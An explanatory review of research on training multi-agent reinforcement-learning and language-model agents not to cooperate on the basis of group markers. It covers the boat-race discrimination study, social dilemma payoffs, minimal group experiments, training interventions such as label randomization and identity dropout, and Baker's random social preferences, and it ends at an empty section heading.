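# Training AI agents not to base cooperation on group markers

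## What cooperation based on group markers is and how it is tested

Marker-keyed cooperation is cooperation that depends on a partner's visible group membership rather than on how the partner behaves. The marker can be any observable feature that does not itself affect the partner's behaviour, such as a colour, a team label or the name of an AI model. Artificial agents that learn alongside other agents can acquire this habit, and several changes to training might prevent it. Whether these changes work depends a good deal on whether the agent is then asked to get along with a new teammate or to give something up for an outsider.

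In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues trained agents, coloured purple or teal, to pair up and row boats across a simulated river. There were no fixed teams, but in some training populations most of the good rowers were one colour and most of the bad rowers the other. The researchers then placed the trained agent among new rowers whose colour was unrelated to their rowing. An agent from a heavily skewed population still chose partners largely by colour, and so passed over willing rowers of the colour that had gone with bad rowing, which could be the agent's own. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a chooser cannot see the quality that matters and relies on a visible trait that has accompanied it in the past. The agents discriminated while choosing partners on the river bank, but once in a boat they nearly always rowed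 properly unless their partner did not.

### How an agent learns a policy

In this research, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. An episode is one complete run of the game, after which the game resets.

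In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two such games, with episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step, the policy received a small colour image of the area around the agent and picked one of eight actions, such as stepping forward or turning. The policy therefore receives colour in the same image as everything else, and nothing in the algorithm marks it as irrelevant.

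Leibo and colleagues also argue that cooperation is a property of whole policies rather than single moves, and that it usually comes in degrees. An agent that cooperates half the time may do so with everybody, or it may always cooperate with purple partners and never with teal ones. The average is the same in both cases, so an experimenter looking for cooperation based on markers has to record results separately for each group.

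Self-play means training an agent only with copies of itself or with the same partners that learn alongside it. The agent's habits fit this narrow set of partners, and it has had no chance to learn which of their features matter.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but cooperating is risky or lowers the individual's own payoff. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. Cooperating means hunting stag in the first game and staying silent in the second. Leibo and colleagues give the payoffs below.

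| Outcome for one player | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*R*, the reward) | 4 | 3 |
| The player cooperates, the partner defects (*S*, the sucker's payoff) | 0 | 0 |
| The player defects, the partner cooperates (*T*, the temptation) | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect (*P*, the punishment) | 1 | 1 |

Greed and fear can each lead a player to defect. Greed applies when *T* is larger than *R*, so a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear applies when *P* is larger than *S*, so a player who expects defection does better by defecting too. The stag hunt contains only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma contains both. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sorts games in the same way, even though it deals with dilemmas whose players have unequal payoffs.

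Suppose a player believes that the partner will cooperate with probability *p*. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 4*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 3*p*, so defecting earns 1 more whatever the value of *p*.

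The stag hunt therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither player gains by changing course alone. In one, both hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that games like the stag hunt are also called games of "assurance" or "trust". How much trust they need depends on the payoffs. In the encyclopedia's example, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag is the better bet only when the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same.

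A marker therefore has a different role in each game. In the stag hunt, a colour that has gone with cooperation can change a player's best move by shifting their estimate of *p* across the threshold. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, even if they are certain what their partner will do. Further rounds in which the partner can retaliate can provide a reason, for example, and a marker can then help the player predict who will reciprocate.

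### Coordinating with a stranger and paying a cost for one

An agent can therefore coordinate well with strangers and still be unwilling to cooperate with them when cooperation requires it to give something up. For example, two robots that share a single score for carrying boxes through a narrow door gain nothing by letting each other down. If they fail, it is probably because their habits clash, so that each waits for the other or both go at once. But if each robot has its own score and can raise it by taking boxes from the other's pile, a robot that coordinates well at the door may still take every box an outsider has.

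An agent may also be willing to share with a stranger but score badly because it misreads the stranger's moves. A low score with a held-out partner, one the agent never met in training, is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. To isolate the marker's effect, an experimenter has to hold the partner's behaviour fixed and change only the label.

Much of the research that bears on the training changes concerns coordination alone, often in games where all players receive the same reward. The boat race falls between the two. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues chose a stag hunt because they wanted a setting in which cooperation is common and nobody has an incentive to abandon it once it is under way. They found that agents chose partners by colour, but this doesn't establish whether the same agents would exploit the other colour if they gained by it.

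### Groups that mean nothing

Social psychologists had shown decades earlier how little it takes for people to favour a group. Henri Tajfel devised what became the minimal group paradigm and first described it in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970). He and his colleagues asked teenagers of 14 and 15 to guess how many dots a screen showed, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately which group his answers had put him in, but had in fact assigned the groups at random. Each participant next divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Participants favoured their own group even though the groups had no shared history, contact or conflict of interest. In the second series of experiments, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that the clearest influence on the awards was the wish for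 the largest possible difference between the groups, even when this meant giving up other advantages. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, add that fairness also influenced the choices, and that participants still favoured their own group when the experimenters told them the assignment was random.

The effect is fairly robust. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, report that Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found it in every country they studied, though its strength varied. Tajfel's experiments differ somewhat from the boat race, however. The colours in the boat race carried real information during training, so an agent that used them was responding to its experience, whereas Tajfel's labels never carried any information. His participants also gave away money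 that could not have been theirs, so their choices cost them nothing and the basic design is not a social dilemma. A later variant by Turner comes closer to one, because people divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous other. They kept relatively less when the other belonged to their own group.

### Five changes to training

In team reshuffling, developers randomly reassign agents to teams for each episode, so an opponent in one episode may be a teammate in the next. In label randomization, they randomly reassign the label each agent or team carries. A purple label, for example, may then mark good partners in one episode and bad ones in another, so no label keeps a fixed meaning. In identity dropout, they hide the identity features from the agent in a random share of episodes, so it needs some way to play without them.

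The remaining two changes are to the agent's training partners. In mixed-population training, the agent trains with partners that differ in behaviour, training history or kind, instead of with copies of itself. In human-partner training, it trains with people or with models that imitate recorded human play.

All five leave the game's payoffs unchanged. This matters most where the game rewards defection, because an agent that has stopped responding to colour may defect against purple and teal alike, which ends the discrimination but also the cooperation. A useful experiment therefore reports how much an agent cooperates with each group as well as the difference between the two.

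### Four tests of generalization

These changes are meant to produce cross-group generalization, which means that an agent cooperates as readily with partners from other groups, including groups it never met in training, as with partners from its own. Experimenters can test for this with a new individual from a known group, a known group with swapped labels, a new group, or humans. People can easily mistake success on one of these tests for success on the others.

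The mildest test is to introduce a new individual from a known group. An agent that has learned from many encounters that teal rowers are reliable may welcome a new one at once while still relying entirely on colour. The test can reveal this only if some newcomers behave differently from what their colour would predict. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues met this condition by making colour and conduct independent in the test population. But every rower in it was still purple or teal, so the result doesn't show how agents would treat a rower of a third colour.

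Swapping the labels of a known group separates the visible marker from the partners who used to carry it. If the reliable rowers now appear in purple and the agent cooperates with whoever wears their old colour, it has failed. If it stays with the reliable rowers, it may be responding to their rowing, as intended, or it may be inferring the old group from another observable feature, such as a manner of moving or, for agents that write, a name or a turn of phrase. If both teams exchange colours completely, an agent that cooperates with anyone who matches its own colour behaves just as before, because its own colour has changed along with its teammates', and so it seems to ignore colour. In the games of Leibo and colleagues, each player appeared light blue to a teammate and red to an opponent. This display directly shows who is on the agent's own team, and exchanging the teams' names would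 leave it unchanged.

A new group, such as orange rowers, is a harder case because the agent has never encountered that colour in training. An agent may pass the swap test because it has met purple and teal players in every role and has learned to ignore the difference between those two colours. Its response to orange players is still hard to predict. It may treat them like the others, or it may treat them differently because theirs is the only unfamiliar colour. New groups also tend to play differently from old ones, so poor results may reflect incompatible habits rather than discrimination.

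Humans differ from the training partners in nearly every respect. They have their own conventions, they are less consistent than a trained policy, and they may hold views about machines that affect how they treat the agent. Any of these differences can make an agent fail with people even if it works well with a new group of artificial partners. Testing an agent with people also differs from telling it that its partners are human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a minimal-group task to agents built on language models. The agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group that the researchers described as human. No people took part in the comparison. The result suggests that an agent can treat humans, or partners labelled as human, well and still be biased against other machines, so success with people would not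 show that it would pass the other three tests.

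## Why a learner uses a marker, and what each intervention changes

An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to use a marker when the marker helps it predict a partner's behaviour or its own reward better than their past interactions alone would. Before its first boat race with a new rower, an agent knows only the rower's colour, but after several races together, colour adds little to its predictions.

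A marker can also predict the agent's own reward when everyone behaves alike. In a game where teammates share a score, helping a teammate raises the agent's score and helping an opponent doesn't, so the agent benefits from knowing who is on its team even if both teams behave the same way.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an observation as material if the best policy without it earns less on average than the best policy with it. Write *m* for the marker, *h* for everything else the agent observes, *a* for its action and *U* for its reward. The marker cannot be material if P(*U* | *a*, *h*, *m*) = P(*U* | *a*, *h*), meaning it adds no information about the reward beyond *a* and *h*. In the paper's example, a university predicts new students' grades from their gender and their high school. The school affects the quality of a student's education and therefore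 the grade, but gender has no effect on the grade, so the best predictor uses the school and can ignore gender.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because information that never changes the best action has no value. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find. If responding to a useless marker doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent has no incentive to stop.

### Statistical discrimination and taste

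Statistical discrimination follows from this condition, since the chooser uses group membership only as a clue to something else. Economists contrast it with taste-based discrimination, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe as an intrinsic preference for one group. A chooser with this preference favours that group even when it knows that members of both groups would make equally good partners, and may accept a lower payoff to do so. Better information about individuals should therefore reduce statistical discrimination but not taste-based discrimination.

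The reward in the boat race did not depend on a partner's colour, so training gave the agents no reason to acquire a taste for one colour. But an agent whose policy no longer changes may keep choosing purple rowers in a new population where colour no longer predicts a partner's behaviour, and to an observer this habit looks much like a taste. Further training in that population could help to distinguish the two, because a habit that no longer increases the agent's reward should fade.

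Agents built on language models are harder to classify because they have learned from human writing before they play any game. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave these agents arbitrary group names and a scripted history of ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and could keep some for itself. When the history showed everyone splitting points evenly, the fifteen OpenAI models favoured their own group by at most 1.6 points. When it showed their own group favouring the other one, all fifteen favoured the other group too, which a fixed preference for their own group would not explain. A label with no history still produced a gap of about two points on most models, so they may also have a weak preference for their own group.

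Chen describes the agents' behaviour as conformity to what they had seen their group do. It was not statistical discrimination in the strict sense either, because the agents got nothing back from what they gave away and so had no payoff to predict. Chen trained none of the models, and the result concerns their behaviour when labels were given in the prompt. Removing the reward for using a marker during training might not affect this kind of conformity.

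### A model of repeated partner choice

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a mathematical model of the boat race before they trained any agents. In each of *k* rounds, an agent chooses a partner, the two play a stag hunt, and both receive their payoffs. The agent can see colours before it chooses, but not how anyone will behave. The probability that its first partner cooperates is ρ.

The model includes four strategies, which differ in how much information the agent uses. A visual unconditional agent always picks partners of the more promising colour and always cooperates. A visual reciprocator also picks by colour, but stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects. An aware reciprocator picks by colour once, watches how everybody behaves in that round, and from then on chooses only cooperators. An omniscient agent knows who the cooperators are from the start and serves as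 an upper limit.

The table gives total payoffs for *R* = 3, *T* = *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and ρ = 0.5.

| Strategy | Total payoff over *k* rounds | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | *k*(ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S*) | 3 | 12 |
| Visual reciprocator | *kR* − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^*k*)(*R* − *S*) | 3.75 | about 21 |
| Aware reciprocator | (*k* − 1)*R* + ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S* | 4.5 | 22.5 |
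| Omniscient | *kR* | 6 | 24 |

The formula for the visual reciprocator starts with *kR*, which the agent would earn if every partner cooperated. It then subtracts *R* − *S* times the number of defectors the agent can expect to meet before it finds a cooperator or runs out of rounds. For eight rounds and ρ = 0.5, that number is just under one, so the agent loses about 3 points out of 24.

These totals show the value of learning from experience when colour predicts little, and the same formulas show the value of colour when it predicts more. Suppose nine in ten partners of one colour cooperate, so that an agent choosing by colour has ρ = 0.9 instead of 0.5. Over eight rounds, the visual unconditional agent's total rises from 12 to 21.6, a gain of 9.6. The aware reciprocator's total rises only from 22.5 to 23.7, a gain of 1.2, because it needs colour for a single choice. Longer acquaintance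 therefore makes the marker less valuable but not worthless, since the agent still has to choose a first partner.

A strongly predictive colour also weakens the incentive to learn a better strategy. An agent that replaces the visual unconditional strategy with the aware one gains 10.5 points over eight rounds at ρ = 0.5, but only 2.1 at ρ = 0.9. So when ρ is high, a learner that has found the colour rule early in training has little to gain from learning to remember individuals, which is harder.

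The model's assumptions favour reciprocators in some respects. They never meet the same defector twice, the aware agent can tell how everyone behaves after one round, and memory and attention carry no penalty. The model also assumes that an agent fully exploits any difference between the colours, whereas the trained agents discriminated roughly in proportion to the bias in their training population.

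### When colour loses its meaning

In that model the agent decides whom to play with. Suppose instead that it must play with whoever it meets and decides only whether to cooperate. With the same payoffs, cooperating earns 3ρ on average and defecting earns 1 whatever the partner does, so cooperating is better when ρ is above one third. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the general rule as ρ/(1 − ρ) > (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *T*). Here the right-hand side is one half, which gives the same threshold of one third.

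Now suppose partners of the agent's own colour cooperate with probability 0.9 and partners of the other colour with probability 0.1. Cooperating earns the agent an average of 2.7 with its own colour and 0.3 with the other, while defecting earns 1 with either. So the agent cooperates with its own colour and defects against the other. If it meets both equally often, it averages 1.85 a round, compared with 1.5 if it cooperated with everybody.

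Making colour uninformative ends the discrimination, but whether the agent then cooperates depends on how often its partners do. If everyone cooperates with probability 0.5, cooperating earns 1.5 with any partner, so the agent cooperates with all of them. If that probability is 0.25, cooperating earns 0.75, so the agent defects against all of them.

Where cooperation is rare, removing the marker can even cause the loss directly. For example, partners of the agent's own colour might cooperate at a rate of 0.4 and those of the other colour at 0.1. An agent that sees colour cooperates with its own group, because cooperating yields an expected payoff of 1.2 and not cooperating yields 1. If developers hide colour, the agent faces an average rate of 0.25 and stops cooperating with anyone.

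The training populations in the boat race could not have revealed this problem, because none had a low overall rate of cooperation. Each contained twenty artificial rowers, ten of them cooperators, and the researchers varied only how the cooperators were divided between purple and teal. In the population with nine purple cooperators and one teal cooperator, the rates were 0.9 and 0.1, as in the example. In the one with five of each, both rates were 0.5.

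Whether the agent can choose its partners also matters. If partners of the two colours cooperate at rates of 0.9 and 0.5, both rates are above one third, so an agent with assigned partners cooperates with everybody. An agent free to choose always picks partners of the more cooperative colour. It may then treat all its partners well while leaving half the population without a partner.

When the partners are also learners, other-colour partners may cooperate at a rate of 0.1 either because they are unreliable with everyone or because they discriminate as the agent does. In the second case, each group cooperates with its own members and defects against the other group, so each group earns more reward by continuing to discriminate. A single agent trained in such a population would lose reward by cooperating with the other group. Changing its training partners would help only if enough of the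 new ones would cooperate with it.

### How a marker without meaning acquires one

In the examples so far, the marker already predicts something. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* (Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez, 2020) models how an initially arbitrary marker could come to predict something. The simulation had 500 agents, each with one of two permanent markers. In each encounter, two agents chose between two actions, and each received 1.5 if their choices matched and 1 if they didn't. Three quarters of encounters were between agents with the same marker.

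Each agent keeps two probabilities of choosing a given action, one for partners who share its marker and one for partners who don't. It also has an aspiration, the payoff it expects. A payoff above the aspiration makes the agent more likely to repeat its action, and a payoff below makes it less likely. If *p* is the probability of the action just taken, *l* the learning rate and *s* the strength of the stimulus, the new probability is *p* + (1 − *p*)*ls* after a good result and *p* + *pls* after a bad one, where *s* is negative. For example, with an aspiration of 1.1, the stimulus can be scaled so that a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as −0.25. At a learning rate of 0.5, an agent that chose an action half the time will then choose it with probability 0.75 after a match and about 0.44 after a mismatch.

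What happens then depends on the aspiration:

- At 1 or below, no payoff disappoints, so agents keep repeating whatever they happened to do first. They match in about half of their encounters.
- Between 1 and 1.25, agents match almost every time. Purple agents settle on one action among themselves and teal agents independently settle on one among themselves, which may or may not be the same. Mixed pairs settle on a convention as well.
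- Above 1.25, disappointments dominate, behaviour stays close to random, and agents again match about half the time.

In the middle range, a marker that at first predicted nothing comes to predict a partner's action because enough other agents respond to it. An earlier version of the paper, *The emergence of segregation* (2020), adds that without markers the whole population would settle on one norm. When one of the two conventions had a higher payoff, agents chose it regardless of their partner's marker. That may not hold for every kind of learner. Ozaita and colleagues note that an earlier bargaining model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, whose agents remembered past encounters, still produced behaviour that depended on markers when outcomes had different payoffs.

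Two features of the model limit what it implies about discrimination. First, the agents have separate probabilities for "same" and "different" from the start, so the model assumes that they attend to the marker and shows only how they use it. Second, the model covers pure coordination, in which no agent gives anything up. Agents with different markers match each other nearly as well as agents with the same marker, so a group-specific norm of this sort need not exclude anyone.

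People did not behave as the model predicts. In an experiment reported in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022) gave 360 participants virtual blue or yellow hats and had them play a similar game in groups of 10 or 20. In almost every session, everyone in the group settled on the same action. A simpler model in which agents ignored the hats fitted the results better. The researchers suggest that a small initial link between hat and action may be necessary for each hat color to develop its own norm, and they deliberately designed the experiment without one.

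A shared marker is weaker support for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) discusses models in which each agent has a policy and an unrelated tag, and can cooperate with agents whose tags resemble its own. This cooperation is unstable because an agent that carries the cooperative tag but defects does better than its neighbours and spreads. The tag then no longer predicts cooperation, so agents have no reason to cooperate with those who carry it.

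### What each intervention leaves in place

Each change to training removes only some of the information a marker carries. The table applies the condition from the start of this section to each change. It shows what a reward-maximizing agent would have reason to do, which is not always what a trained agent does.

| Change to training | What it removes | What can remain useful to the agent |
|---|---|---|
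| Team reshuffling, where labels follow the team | Fixed teammates and opponents | "Same label as me", which still identifies teammates |
| Team reshuffling, where individuals keep their labels | The link between label and team | Any link between label and individual conduct |
| Label randomization | The lasting meaning of a particular label | Sameness, and the label's meaning within one episode |
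| Identity dropout | The label, in some episodes | The label, whenever it is visible |
| Hiding labels completely | The label | Proxies such as names, writing style or manner of moving |
| Mixed population | The narrow range of partners | The label, if behaviour in the pool goes with it |
| Human-partner training | The lack of human behaviour in training | Signs that a partner is human, if people behave differently |

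Whether reshuffling teams works depends on whether a label belongs to the team or to the individual agent. Suppose agents wear red or blue for one episode, according to their team. Each agent meets the same individuals as both teammates and opponents, so it cannot learn that certain individuals are enemies. But a matching colour still predicts shared reward as well as it did before, because everyone wearing that colour is on the same team. If agents instead keep their colours permanently and join teams at random, a teammate is about as likely to be one colour as the other, so matching colours no longer identify teammates.

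Reshuffling breaks the link between colour and team, but colour can still be useful if it is linked to conduct. In the boat race, the researchers drew five partners at random from the pool for each episode, and colour could still predict who would row well.

In one version of Ozaita and colleagues' model, agents move at random between two separate populations, which is close to reshuffling. Without movement, the two populations arrived at the same rule for partners with a different marker in 45 per cent of runs. With enough movement, they arrived at the same rules for both different-marker and same-marker partners in every run. Movement made the two populations alike, but this measure does not show that agents in either one stopped responding to markers.

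Randomizing labels prevents an agent from learning that purple is good and teal is bad. But if teammates still share a label within each episode, the agent can learn that its own label is good, whatever its colour. An agent with memory can also learn what a label means within each episode. After two bad encounters with teal partners, it may avoid teal for the rest of the episode, and training will reward this if conduct does correlate with colour in that episode. Developers could assign labels to individuals independently of both team and conduct, so that sharing a label would no longer be a useful cue either. But if the label is the only sign of team membership, agents would then need another way to recognize their teammates.

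Identity dropout trains the agent for episodes in which it cannot see labels. In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent does best to cooperate with everyone when labels are hidden, which earns 1.5 a round. When labels are visible, it still does best to discriminate, which earns 1.85. This advantage of 0.35 is the same whether developers hide labels in a tenth of episodes or nine tenths. An agent that can tell the two situations apart therefore has reason to learn a separate policy for each. Its habits from one may still carry over to the other, but that would result from how it learns, not from its incentives. Dropout's benefit is clearest when developers also hide labels in deployment.

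Completely hiding the marker removes that incentive only if nothing else reveals the group. In the grade example of Everitt and colleagues, an applicant's race is not an input to the predictor. But race affects which school a student attends, so the best predictor responds to race through the school. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race, but makes the predictions less accurate. Similarly, an agent that cannot see team colours may recognize a team by how its members move. Hiding the movements as well would be drastic, because they may also be the best evidence of whether an individual is about to cooperate.

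The same example shows why one check for proxies can mislead. When the predictor already has an applicant's school as an input, adding race would not improve its predictions. Similarly, giving a trained agent the hidden label back may not raise its reward, because the proxy may already supply all the useful information in the label. An unchanged reward therefore doesn't show that group membership has stopped affecting the agent's behaviour.

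Language-model agents can use names as proxies for group labels. When Chen hid the labels but left the agents' names visible, favouritism persisted. When the same candidates appeared under new names, it fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had been recognizing individuals whose groups they remembered, so the result doesn't show that they could infer a stranger's group. They might be able to infer it from writing style, since different models write differently. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates style from visible labels by mislabelling agents, and attributes the effect it found to the labels.

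A mixed population gives the agent more to learn about individuals, because partners differ in ways that colour alone can't predict. It helps against discrimination only if partners' behaviour doesn't vary with the marker. If a developer added many mostly cooperative partners who all carried one model's name, the pool would be more varied, but the name would also become a better predictor of cooperation. The overall level of cooperation matters too. In the stag hunt above, an agent learns to defect against everyone if only a quarter of the partners with each marker cooperate.

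The same difficulty arises with human partners. If people in training forgive mistakes more often than programs do, an agent that can recognize people has a reason to treat them differently. It may learn to cooperate with humans and keep defecting against unfamiliar machines, or do the reverse if the humans it trained with were quicker to exploit it.

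## Reinforcement-learning experiments that change who partners with whom

If a marker is useful only when it predicts partners' behaviour, an agent should rely on it less after training with partners whose behaviour it predicts less well. The boat race experiment tested this directly by varying only how the rowers' behaviour was related to their colour. Other experiments have changed an agent's partners or teams in other ways, but few gave the partners labels, so they provide less direct evidence.

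### The boat race

Each episode had six players and either two or eight races. In each race, the players had 65 steps to walk along the bank and choose a boat, and then 230 steps to row across to apples that gave reward. A boat needed two rowers, who could each paddle or flail. If both paddled, the boat moved one cell every three steps. Flailing had only a 10 per cent chance of moving the boat at each step, and it took half a point from a partner who was paddling. When three of the other five players paddled, a player who paddled earned about 800 points over eight races, compared with about 490 for one who flailed.

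Besides its colour, each player had a badge, a pattern of four pixels that identified it throughout an episode. The researchers assigned new badges for every episode but never changed the colours. An agent could therefore learn over many episodes that purple players row well, but it had to learn about individuals again in each episode.

The partners were bots, agents whose policies the researchers froze after training. During that training, a cooperator gained 5 extra points each time it paddled and lost 5 each time it flailed, and a defector received the reverse. This made the bots very consistent. Over 350 episodes, the cooperators never flailed, and the defectors paddled twice and flailed more than 200,000 times.

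Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues assembled these bots into eleven training communities. At one extreme, all ten purple bots cooperated and all ten teal bots defected. At the other, the colours were reversed, and the remaining communities covered the steps between, including an even split. For each community, the researchers trained new agents with four architectures: two learning algorithms, A3C and the more advanced V-MPO, each with and without an LSTM. An LSTM is a network component that carries information from one step to the next, and an agent needs this memory to recognize a badge from an earlier race. The researchers trained 176 agents across both colours and both episode lengths, but only two for each combination of community, architecture and length. Chance differences between training runs could therefore affect any single comparison, though they would affect the overall pattern less.

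Each trained agent then played 50 test episodes with held-out bots whose colour was unrelated to their rowing.

### The discrimination index

To measure discrimination, the researchers counted how often an agent shared a boat with each kind of bot. Write *P*(pc) for the number of races with purple cooperators, *P*(pd) for purple defectors, and *P*(tc) and *P*(td) for the teal ones. The discrimination index is

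*D* = |*P*(pc) − *P*(tc)| + |*P*(pd) − *P*(td)| − |*P*(pc) − *P*(pd)| − |*P*(tc) − *P*(td)|

The first two terms grow when the agent favours one colour among bots that behave alike, and the last two grow when it favours one kind of behaviour among bots of the same colour. The invented counts below illustrate this for one race in each of 50 episodes.

| How the agent chooses | Purple cooperators | Purple defectors | Teal cooperators | Teal defectors | *D* |
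|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by colour | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Mostly by behaviour | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | −30 |
| Mostly purple cooperators | 35 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In simulations, an agent that chose at random scored between −10 and 10 in 95 per cent of cases. One that chose only by colour scored between 28 and 48, and one that knew everyone's behaviour and chose only by behaviour scored between −48 and −28. The last row of the table shows a weakness of the index. An agent that accepts only purple cooperators scores zero, the same as an agent with no preference, even though it rejects every teal cooperator.

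The trained agents had these scores in their first and last races:

| Agents | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only agents with memory discriminated less at the end of an episode than at the beginning. Agents trained on eight races also discriminated less than those trained on two, even in the first race, when they had no experience with their current partners. Colour was probably less useful to them because they had known their partners for longer in training, as the researchers' mathematical model predicts.

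The lowest scores fall within the range for random choice, but these figures do not separate agents from balanced and skewed communities. The index rose roughly linearly with the skew of the community. Agents from the balanced community had a slightly negative index in the last race, while those from heavily skewed communities always had a positive one, sometimes close to the maximum. Even V-MPO agents with memory and eight races did not reliably ignore colour.

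The researchers also report that agents with and without memory consistently failed to pair up with cooperators in the last race, and that all of them behaved more like the simplest strategy in the model, which picks by colour and never leaves. These findings count against the possibility that a low score among agents with memory means they still chose partners of one colour but had learned to leave the defectors, which would also move the index towards zero.

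The trained agents' discrimination fell in a straight line as the skew in the training population was reduced, so even a small reduction made them discriminate a little less. The model predicts no change from a small reduction. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, because a random draw of five bots from the community sometimes went against the general pattern. Partly balancing the training population may therefore help somewhat.

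The same random draw gave every agent a new mix of partners in each episode. This did not stop agents in the skewed communities from learning to discriminate while colour predicted how agents behaved across the whole pool.

The researchers trained every agent from scratch in a single community. They never moved an agent that had learned to discriminate into a balanced community and continued its training. The experiment is therefore evidence about preventing bias, and it does not show whether developers can retrain an agent that is already biased or how long this would take.

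### Redrawing each agent's stake in the others

In most team games, teammates share their rewards completely and opponents share nothing. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead divided the agents at the start of each episode into random groups, some with only one member. Within a group, each agent received a randomly weighted average of its own reward and the other members' rewards.

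Suppose Alice and Bob are in one group and Carol is alone. Alice draws a weight of 0.8 for her own reward and 0.4 for Bob's, which are scaled to add up to 1, giving two thirds and one third. If Alice earns 3 points in the game and Bob earns 6, she receives 2 + 2 = 4. Bob has his own weights, so he may give Alice's reward more weight than she gives his. Carol receives only what she earns. In the next episode, Alice may be Carol's partner and receive no share of Bob's reward.

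Agents saw these weights with random noise added. Baker drew the amount of noise separately for each agent and each relationship, and told the agent how noisy its information was. Alice might therefore know that she and Bob were allies while Bob was very unsure. Baker reasoned that an agent unsure whether another is a friend has to watch how cooperative the other one is and respond to that.

To find out whether the agents would cooperate without shared rewards, he tested them in the original game, where each agent kept all of its own reward and had exact information about this. These settings were at the edge of the range the agents had met in training, so the input was not of an unfamiliar kind. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random stakes cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more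 against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They had learned reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

Baker then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

- When both agents received the same noisy information, they ended up defecting all the time.
- When they had the same level of uncertainty but different noise, they cooperated with each other but often went on cooperating with a partner that always defected.
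- When teammates shared rewards almost equally and everybody knew exactly who shared with whom, reciprocity never emerged.

The last of these conditions is the closest to ordinary team reshuffling, since Baker still redrew the groups every episode but let the agents see who was in them. It involved only two agents, who were either on the same team or alone, so it cannot show how larger teams would treat each other. But it suggests that changing teams is not enough to make agents pay attention to how others behave when they can look up who is on which team.

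Baker used a three-agent version to test whether agents could judge a partner they had only watched. Two agents played in each round while the third looked on. Baker kept the trained agent out until the last round, then paired it with a partner that had either always cooperated or always defected. Agents trained with uncertainty usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector. Agents trained without uncertainty, or only on their own rewards, did not. An agent that can judge a partner this way could do without a marker when it meets a stranger, as long as it has observed the stranger first.

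In a harder test, the agent first played with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a constant defector, and finally played both. It cooperated more with its old partner than with the defector, by up to 60 per cent in some training runs, though its choices were far from perfect. This happened only when training included many games against earlier versions of the agents.

Random stakes also led agents to form their own teams. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each chose another agent or sat out. Two agents who chose each other earned 2 points each. If the choice was not mutual, the agent that made it lost 2 points and the agent it chose gained 1. Agents trained on their own rewards formed no teams and earned nothing, while agents trained with random stakes paired off and often stayed together until the end of the episode.

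Another game, Oasis, is less encouraging. Three agents had to survive on food that could support only two of them, and they could attack one another. With random stakes, fewer agents died overall, but up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, because the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. The two cooperated only with each other, even though none of the agents had a group marker. Training that makes agents better at forming alliances can evidently also make them better at excluding others.

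Baker gave no agent a group label, so the experiments do not show whether his agents would have ignored one. He also reports informally that agents generally did better when he told them they were highly uncertain, even though nobody shared rewards and the information they received was accurate. A developer who deployed such agents would therefore have to decide what to tell them about their own uncertainty.

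### Varied partners without shared rewards

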